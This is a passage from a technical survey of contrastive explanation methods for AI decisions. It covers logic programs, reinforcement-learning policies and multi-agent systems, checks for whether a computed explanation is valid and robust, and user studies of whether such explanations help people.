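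In *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation* (2022), Borg and Bex call the common part the answer to "why P *given* Q?". They answer "why P *despite* Q?" with those reasons for the fact that are absent from the foil's explanation. In their example, John got a loan and Harry didn't. A "despite" answer might be that John's income is above 100,000. A "given" answer might be that only one person could get a loan and John came first, which explains both outcomes. For Miller's bi-factual questions, they also define versions that compare two different sets of acceptable arguments. The 2025 and 2026 papers on knowledge bases mentioned in the first section likewise compare two individuals.

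### Logic programs

The lender could also write its rules as an answer-set program, where "not" means that the program can't derive the statement:

- reject if high debt and not exempt
- exempt if student loan and not expired
- approve if sufficient income, not reject and not abroad
- refer if not reject and not approve

The program derives "reject" for the applicant, whose facts are high debt, student loan, expired, sufficient income and abroad. Tracing the rules shows that high debt and the lack of an exemption support this result, and that the rejection and living abroad block approval.

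A program can find out what would have to change by enforcing the foil and solving again, as with plans. It requires "approve" and has the solver remove as few of the applicant's facts as possible. The smallest solutions remove two facts: "abroad" and either "expired" or "high debt". This search finds the obstacle that the intersection of the two lists missed. Eiter and colleagues (2023) also base contrastive explanations for answer-set programs on counterfactual changes to the program.

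Someone has to rule out changes the applicant can't make, as with recourse for linear models. Finding even one answer set is also NP-hard in general for programs that use "not".

Some programs have several answer sets. If the lender's only two rules were "reject if not approve" and "approve if not reject", one answer set would contain "reject" and the other "approve". Both would follow from the same facts, so no fact about the applicant would explain why the lender rejected her rather than approving her. The explanation would be whatever made the solver return the answer set containing "reject", such as a stated preference or the order of its search.

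## Reinforcement-learning policies

A planner can enforce a foil and search again because it has a model of its task. In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* usually has no such model and learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the current situation, or *state*, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state.

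Many agents choose actions by their *action value*, the expected total reward from taking an action now and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Researchers write the value of action a in state s as Q(s, a) and call it a Q-value. Since Q already stands for the foil here, we write val(s, a) instead.

Suppose a car in a driving simulator comes up behind a slow truck and brakes. Someone who asks why it didn't overtake could mean three different foils:

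- **Another action now:** the car pulls out at this step.
- **Another course of action:** over several steps, the car pulls out, passes the truck and returns to its lane.
- **Another policy:** the car drives like last year's software, which overtakes whenever the road is clear.

If the policy is a neural network with one score per action, the methods for neural classifiers can show which features of the state favoured braking over pulling out. They can also search for a similar state in which the car would pull out. However, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such counterfactual methods only in simplified environments like Gridworld and Atari games. Neither kind of explanation shows what the car can expect to gain by braking, because the gain comes later.

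### Splitting the action values

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), use the fact that a reward is often a sum of meaningful components. Their agent learns one action value per component, and the explanation is the fact's values minus the foil's. With invented numbers for the car:

| Component | Brake | Pull out | Difference |
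|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Comfort | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Score for keeping to the route | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Speed | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

With many components, the full list is hard to read, so the program reports the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 4. The program adds advantages from the largest down. Safety gives 3, and safety and comfort together give 5, so the program reports these two and leaves out the score.

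A companion rule selects the disadvantages that make each of these advantages necessary. It removes the smallest chosen advantage, which leaves 5 − 2 = 3, and then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 3. The speed disadvantage is exactly 3, which isn't enough alone, so the rule selects speed and fuel. If the difference in speed were −3.1, speed alone would be enough, so a tiny change in a learned value can add a reason to the explanation or remove one.

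Juozapaitis and colleagues used these explanations to examine agents that land a simulated spacecraft. The designers had added *shaping rewards*, which guide learning by rewarding progress, such as getting closer to the landing pad. Unlike the total action values, the explanations showed that the agents fired the engine mainly because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

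Computing the explanation requires one evaluation of the value network and a subtraction, but no simulator. However, the agent has to receive the reward components separately during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to *actor-critic* methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. In such an agent, the value network may assign a higher value to the foil than to the fact, in which case its values don't explain the choice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by time step, which would show whether the car's safety benefit comes immediately or a minute later.

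### Wrong values for the foil

The component values must all be based on the same future actions. To update them, the program of Juozapaitis and colleagues finds the action with the highest *total* value in the next state and uses that action for every component. An earlier method, HRA, uses each component's own best action. In a grid world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold value was computed as if it would go for the gold next, and its treasure value as if it would take the treasure. The sum therefore included both rewards, even though taking the treasure would have ended the game and given up the gold.

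Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their updates converge to the correct component values when the agent stores each value in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and in real training the agent tries some actions rarely. Suppose the agent explores in 10% of its steps by picking one of four actions at random. In 1,000 visits to a state, it takes its preferred action about 925 times and each of the others about 25 times. If the total reward after an action has a standard deviation of 10, the average has a standard error of 0.33 for the preferred action and 2 for each of the others. An error of 2 is larger than the car's advantage of 1.5 for braking.

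So the values are least reliable for the actions that contrastive questions concern. Less exploration makes this worse. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that their explanations need accurate values for actions the policy would not choose. Some errors are easy to spot. In the landing task, for example, HRA assigned large positive values to components that can only be penalties, and the researchers traced this to the optimiser used in training.

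*Know your Trajectory* (2025) used simulation to check gaps in action values. In the Acrobot task, it tried deviations from the run ranked highest by the usual gap, and several reached the goal faster.

### Embedded self-predictions

People may want explanations in terms other than the components of the reward. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) lets the designer choose other features of future events, such as how much damage each type of unit will do in a strategy game. One network predicts the total of each feature if the agent takes an action and then follows its own policy. A second network combines these predictions into the action value. Both networks have to be part of the agent from the start of training, so this method can't explain an already trained agent of another design.

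The combination need not be a sum, so Lin and colleagues divide the difference in value with integrated gradients, using the foil action's predictions as the reference. This settles the choice of reference that made attributions ambiguous for linear models. Suppose the car's value is the probability of arriving safely times the points for punctuality. Braking gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pulling out gives 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. On the straight line between the two predictions, punctuality averages 12 and safety averages 0.75, so the contributions are

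- safety: (0.9 − 0.6) × 12 = +3.6
- punctuality: (10 − 14) × 0.75 = −3.0

They add up to 0.6, the difference in value. The program can then pick the smallest sufficient set of advantages as before.

The extra structure did not make the agents noticeably worse. In two control tasks, their performance did not differ significantly from that of standard agents. In a strategy game, the version with 17 features won nearly every match against its training opponent.

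The explanations also exposed mistakes. One agent had to balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart on the track. Near the right edge it pushed the cart left, mainly because of the cart's position. It also pushed left near the left edge, according to the explanation because of the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there. In the strategy game, an agent facing a large attack in the bottom lane had the resources to defend but bought only one building there and lost. It did so mainly because of the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. It had never lost to such an attack in training.

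In both cases the explanation accurately described the agent, but the agent's predictions about its environment were wrong. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its parts add up to the difference in value, even if the predictions are inaccurate. They did not test the explanations on users.

### Running the foil

Another way to find out what the foil would lead to is to try it in a simulator. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, first turn the question into a policy and then compare it with the agent's:

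1. **Bonus.** Add a bonus to the value of each action the question names. Pulling out is worth 1.5 less than braking, so any bonus above 1.5 makes the car pull out. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the starting state, by the factor exp(−(d/σ)²), so that the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. **Simulation.** Run both policies from the same state for at least 3σ steps. Each such run is a *rollout*.
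3. **Translation.** Use classifiers to turn states and outcomes into concepts people know, such as "next to a trap".
4. **Comparison.** Report what happens under the agent's policy but not under the foil, or all the differences in both directions.

The bonus lets the agent depart from the request when doing so increases long-term reward, which forcing the actions would not. The printed formula subtracts the learned action's immediate reward from the foil action's. This gives a penalty whenever the foil action's reward is lower, so the subtraction must be reversed. The foil can also end sooner than the asker intended. For example, if the gap is constant and the bonus starts 10% above it, with a one-step lookahead, the bonus no longer closes the gap beyond a distance of about 0.31σ.

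Van der Waa and colleagues use one rollout per policy and always take the most probable next state. One rollout is enough if each action has only one possible result. But if overtaking causes a crash in 5% of cases, the most probable rollout contains no crash, and the explanation omits what may be the main reason for braking. If next states are instead sampled according to their probabilities, 20 rollouts have a 64% chance of including at least one crash, and 100 have a 99% chance. Estimating the crash rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 rollouts.

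The rollouts also need a simulator or a model of the environment learned from data. A learned model is trained on little data about what follows actions the agent avoids, so it can be wrong in the same places as the action values. Lin and colleagues object that simulation can be resource-intensive or impossible, and that its results are unrelated to how the agent formed its preference. Suppose the car brakes because it greatly overestimates the risk of a crash. Someone who wants to correct the agent needs the action values to see why the car braked, and the rollouts to see that overtaking would have been fine.

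In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for a small grid world. They tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action, and more information to less. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in this task. They did not test what people understood.

### What happens after the foil

An action value is the expected return from taking one foil action and then following the *old* policy. If the car has never learned to overtake, it may pull out, brake, and drop back behind the truck, so pulling out could have a value of −0.5. A complete overtaking manoeuvre might have a value of 2.5, more than the 1 for braking. The question "why brake rather than pull out at this step?" then has a good answer, but "why brake rather than overtake?" doesn't, because the car should have overtaken. The two questions coincide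 only when the policy is optimal, because no continuation is then better than the policy's own.

To answer a question about a course of action, the program has to apply the foil throughout the manoeuvre. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn questions into such foils for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A user can ask for a fixed pump voltage over an interval, for more "conservative" or "opposite" behaviour, or for a different controller, which a language model writes as code. Other language models check and debug the code before the simulation.

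When a user asked about the opposite behaviour, the simulation showed that one tank's level would no longer have moved away from its target at first, but the other's would have moved away more strongly, making control worse overall. No single voltage would reveal this contrastive reason. GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation when its instructions included examples. Kim and colleagues did not run a user study.

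In one example, the foil policy is a simpler controller that switches the pumps between two settings. It runs for 200 of the 8,000 simulated seconds, and then the original policy takes over. This shows the effect of using the foil policy briefly, but not how the plant would run if the foil policy replaced the original. To show that, it has to stay in control until the end of the simulation.

When the foil is an entire policy, an explanation can also compare what it and the agent's policy do in each state. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes explanations that refer the user to a familiar policy where the two agree and spell out the agent's behavior only where they differ. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) shows an old and an updated policy side by side. In an online study, demonstrations chosen to show salient differences between the two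 policies helped users judge whether their feedback had improved the agent, and counteracted their assumption that feedback always helps.

### Action-influence models

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain actions by the chain of effects that leads to a reward. Before training, someone draws a graph of which variables affect which, and labels the arrows with actions. During training, the program uses regression to fit an equation for each effect. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one equation for every pair of an action and a variable. Madumal and colleagues used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables, which would require 36 equations.

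Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the foil is a barracks. The program follows the chain from each action to the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. It then compares the current state with the one in which, according to the equations, a barracks would be the better choice. The agent has one supply depot and would need three for a barracks to be better, so the explanation is that it builds a depot because it needs more depots to reach the goal. The explanation includes only variables that differ, as Lipton's difference condition requires.

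The equations describe the game and not the policy network, so the chain may not be what the network responded to. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 68.4% in the landing task and 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well.

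They also ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the game and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
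| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal chain did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Since participants could ask both kinds of question, the study doesn't show how much the contrastive answers contributed.

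### Several agents

When several agents work together, one may act as it does because of what another did. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) describes how reward decomposition can also be applied to cooperating agents. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby cells. A user might ask why robots 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete.

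The program simulates the team, for example 100 times, and records which tasks came before which. It compares the user's situation with those in which the two robots completed C, and computes the shortest logical formula that distinguishes them. The answer might be that task B *may* need to be completed first. The program uses "may" when the recordings don't establish a task's order relative to C, because the robots have no common clock.

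In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of features, but every explanation in the tests took less than a second. The explanations can still be vague. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, a related explanation of *when* the robots do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. The method also needs runs in which the robots complete C. Without them, it has nothing to compare with, and the program would have to simulate a different policy.

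Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 21 people, each of whom used both this method and an older one that merges separate explanations for each robot. Participants answered significantly more "why not" questions correctly with the new method (t(20) = 13.23, p ≤ 0.01), though each person answered only two such questions per method. The older method never reports uncertain conditions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better contrast and how much from using the word "may" to mark those conditions.

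## Checking a computed explanation

A program can follow any of these methods correctly and still return a misleading explanation if its surrogate is inaccurate, its reference is unsuitable or its search is too short. Five checks catch many of these errors. The first takes a single query, but the fourth may require retraining the model many times.

### Does the changed input yield the foil?

The program runs the model on the changed input and checks that the output is the foil. The explanation fails if the model gives any other output, including a third one. For example, the projection in the lender's linear model led to "refer" instead of "approve". The program should test the values the asker will see, after any rounding. In the three-tree forest, an income of 3.51 and a debt of 1.5 lead to approval. If the explanation rounds the income to 3.5, tree B votes to reject, and the forest's output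 changes to rejection.

Scoring only successful searches hides these failures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, used a method that steers the search towards typical examples of the target class. It found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 25 of 60 heart patients and 211 of 423 people in a dataset with seven obesity levels. More than half of the searches failed on every dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, account for such failures by multiplying three rates: the share of requests that return a candidate, the share of candidates that yield the foil, and the share of those valid candidates that still yield it after the model changes. For one method on wine data, this gives 100% × 72.8% × 93.1% ≈ 67.8%. That method searches on a linear surrogate, which probably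 explains why more than a quarter of its candidates were invalid even before the model changed.

### Does removing the credited features shrink the score difference?

To check an attribution, the program replaces the features that received the most credit for the fact and measures how far the score difference falls. It then does the same with random sets of the same number of features. Suppose the difference for a 20-word text is 2, and replacing the two highest-ranked words lowers it to 0.6. The attribution passes if only 3 of 100 random pairs lower the difference that far, and fails if 40 do.

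The test result depends on what replaces a removed feature. With zero as the reference, debt gets the most credit in the lender's linear model. But suppose the test replaces the applicant's value with that of the approved person with an income of 4, a debt of 1.5 and 3 years in the job. Removing debt then lowers the score difference by 0.9, while removing a random feature lowers it by 1.07 on average. The attribution fails the test only because the two use different references. With the same reference for both, a linear model always passes, because each feature's credit equals the change from removing it. The test is informative only for models in which features interact.

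Liedeker and colleagues cite the 2023 M4 benchmark, in which common measures of an attribution's faithfulness often correlated only weakly and could rank methods in contradictory ways. Passing one removal test is therefore limited evidence of faithfulness, and the reported result should state what replaced the removed input.

### Redundant causes

A correct attribution can also fail the removal test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so it still shatters if one rock is taken away, and a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

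Suppose a lender's network gives "reject" a score 2 points higher than "approve" if an applicant has a recent default, an overdrawn account or both, and 1 point lower if she has neither. For an applicant with both, removing only the default or only the overdraft leaves the difference at 2, while removing both lowers it to −1. Shapley values computed against a baseline applicant with neither would rightly credit each feature with 1.5 points, but a test that removes one feature at a time would make each look irrelevant.

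The program should therefore test pairs as well. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, but the ten with the most credit form only 45. To catch larger groups of redundant features, the program would need to test larger sets, and the number of sets grows quickly with their size.

Running the test in reverse, by adding each feature separately to a file that has neither, takes less computation. Adding either the default or the overdraft raises the difference from −1 to 2. Mueller recommends testing in both directions because the reverse test misses features that have an effect only together.

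Parts of a network can also act as backups that have an effect only when another part is disabled, and researchers have observed such backups in language models. To find them, the program disables the parts it has already found and searches again. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of several parts of a large language model causing the same effect at once, though redundancy in general is common.

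### Does the explanation change with the foil?

The program computes the explanation again for a second foil. In an example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the foil is borrowing someone else's card, only two parts remain, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own. If the program gave all six parts for every foil, it would be explaining only the fact.

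However, the same evidence can be correct for two foils, as it was for "she" and "her" when Yin and Neubig explained why a model wrote "he". To check whether identical explanations are correct, the program changes one feature at a time and compares how much the two foils' scores change. If both scores always change by the same amount, the explanations should be identical; otherwise, identical explanations are wrong.

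In the lender's linear model, another year in the job raises the score for approve by 0.4 and lowers the score for refer by 0.3, so the credit for employment must depend on the foil. Measured from the same approved person as before, this credit is +1.2 when the foil is approve and −0.2 when the foil is refer. An attribution of +1.2 for both foils would have been computed without taking the foil into account.

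Counterfactual inputs that pass the first check can't fail this one completely, because the model can't give two different foils for the same input. If the model has only two possible outputs, there is no second foil to try, and the plain and contrastive maps may correctly be the same, as they nearly were for the film reviews in Eberle and colleagues' study.

### Is the explanation stable?

Many methods use random samples or starting points, so the program should run them with several seeds. Suppose one run produces an explanation with income and debt, and another produces one with income and years in the job. The two explanations share one of three features, so their Jaccard coefficient is 0.33. If changing the seed alters the explanation as much as changing the foil does, a user can't tell a real contrast from noise. Using more samples usually reduces the variation between seeds.

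A small change to the input can change the explanation even when nothing is wrong with the method. In the lender's single decision tree, take an applicant with a debt of 2, 1 year in the job and an income of 4.4. Her nearest approved input has 0.5 less debt, which is a smaller change than the income increase of just over 0.6 that she would otherwise need. If her income were 4.6, the nearest approved input would have just over 0.4 more income and the same debt. A difference of 2,000 in income therefore changes the advice from reducing debt to raising income, because the two changes are almost the same size at an income of 4.5.

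### Equally near answers

Such ties are common. If a model outputs the foil whenever any three of ten yes-or-no features flip, there are 120 equally near counterfactuals. With continuous features, there can be infinitely many. For example, if changing either of two features by one unit closes the gap to the foil by the same amount, every way of splitting the change between them has the same Manhattan distance.

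A program that returns one of these answers has chosen it by some accident of the search, and the asker may take it for the only one. It should instead report:

- one example for each set of features that could change, including near ties (say, within 10% of the smallest distance)
- whether the list is complete
- how it chose the answer it shows first

An exact solver can complete the list by excluding each set of features it has found and solving again until the distance exceeds the limit. A gradient search lists only the sets it happens to find. If one feature changes in every answer on a complete list, the applicant can't stay within the limit without changing it. The applicant with an income of 4.5 should hear that she can either pay off 5,000 of debt or earn just over 5,000 more.

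### Does the answer survive retraining?

A nearest counterfactual lies just beyond the boundary between two outputs. When the lender retrains its model, the boundary shifts slightly. If the boundary is equally likely to shift in either direction, about half of these counterfactuals no longer produce the alternative output.

Kostrzewa and Zięba measured this on four datasets with two outputs. They trained five networks on each dataset and made 200 changed versions of every network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The kinds included new random starting weights, resampled or added training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights. They kept the counterfactuals the same. Those from the basic search by Wachter and colleagues remained valid under 52% to 68% of the changes, depending on the dataset. Yet even the most disruptive kind of change altered only 4.9%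 of the networks' predictions on test data.

The table shows the average survival rate on two of the datasets. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| How the method chooses a counterfactual | Survival, credit data | Distance, credit data | Survival, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest training case | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
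| APΔS: withstands small random changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| BetaRCE: holds for most of a set of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RobX: foil's score stays high and steady nearby | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |

On the credit data, counterfactuals from the most reliable methods required about twice as much change to the input as those from the basic search. APΔS produced counterfactuals that were both closer to the input and more robust on that data. On the breast cancer data, however, only 11% of its counterfactuals stayed valid when the model was retrained from new starting weights, compared with 94% under the small weight changes it was designed for. A guarantee against one kind of model change may therefore be little evidence of robustness to another.

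*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set this trade-off by choosing the average probability that a group of models must assign to the foil. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Forel and colleagues' method for random forests, which guarantees a given probability that an explanation still holds after random retraining.

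A lender can run this check by retraining its own model 20 times. If only 11 of the new models approve the changed input, the advice is fragile. Even if all 20 approve it, as many as 14% of models retrained this way could reject it (at 95% confidence). An explanation that fails the check can still be correct about today's model, but the applicant should know that it failed before she spends a year following the advice.

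### Is the change realistic and possible?

One test of realism compares the changed input with real cases. The *trust score* is the changed input's average distance to the nearest cases of any other class, divided by its average distance to the nearest cases of the foil's class. If the three nearest approved applicants are on average 0.5 away from the changed input and the three nearest rejected ones 0.4, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A score below 1 is a warning, because an input that is supposed to be approved is closer to rejected applicants than to approved ones.

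Whether the asker can make the change depends on her circumstances. In the lender's linear model, another 1.33 years in the job would get the applicant approved, but that doesn't help if she needs the loan within six months. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. This is a reason to let users rate the possible changes before the search, as GAM Coach does.

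Automatic metrics are a poor substitute for asking people to rate explanations. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, and compared the ratings with seven common metrics. Only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating across all datasets, and its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation. The number of changed features and the distance had correlations below 0.1. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data. The study had at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations within each one, but a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human ratings.

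### Do contrastive explanations help people?

An explanation can pass all five checks without improving anyone's decisions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Each person completed five tasks alone, 14 with one of five kinds of support, and five more alone. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of the tasks. A plain explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's suggestion, and a contrastive one gave only the differences between the suggested exercise and another, the foil. The foil was the exercise a model predicted most people would choose, a random exercise, or the participant's own earlier answer.

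| Support | Correct afterwards, working alone | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Plain explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned 0.35 standard deviations more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from plain explanations (p = 0.02). The contrasts didn't help them choose correctly while they had support (56% of tasks, compared with 58% for plain explanations). They also didn't make people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, perhaps partly because the foil was wrong whenever the AI was.

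The contrast with the participant's own answer is closest to a question with a given foil, but it did not lead to significantly more learning than a plain explanation. Participants who saw it also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted choice. But they had not asked for an explanation. The program criticised every answer that differed from its own, and people may resent that more than a reply to their own question.

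How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. In Yin and Neubig's study, too, ratings of usefulness rose far more than accuracy did. Studies that measure only satisfaction or trust therefore can't show whether people make better decisions.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* analysed trust and preference among 104 people who read about a pancake robot and a rescue drone, with full, contrastive or no explanations. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. When all participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred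 the full explanation, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula. The contrastive explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which participants may have wanted to know.

Other studies had similarly mixed results. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations and found that contrastive ones were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system liked contrastive explanations but reported a higher workload. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) did measure accuracy and found no differences between the kinds of AI support, though counterfactuals came closest to improving it.

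*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures what an explanation adds to a decision by comparing people's accuracy with and without it. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so their results show how contrastive and plain explanations compare, but not whether either leads to better decisions than the suggestion alone.
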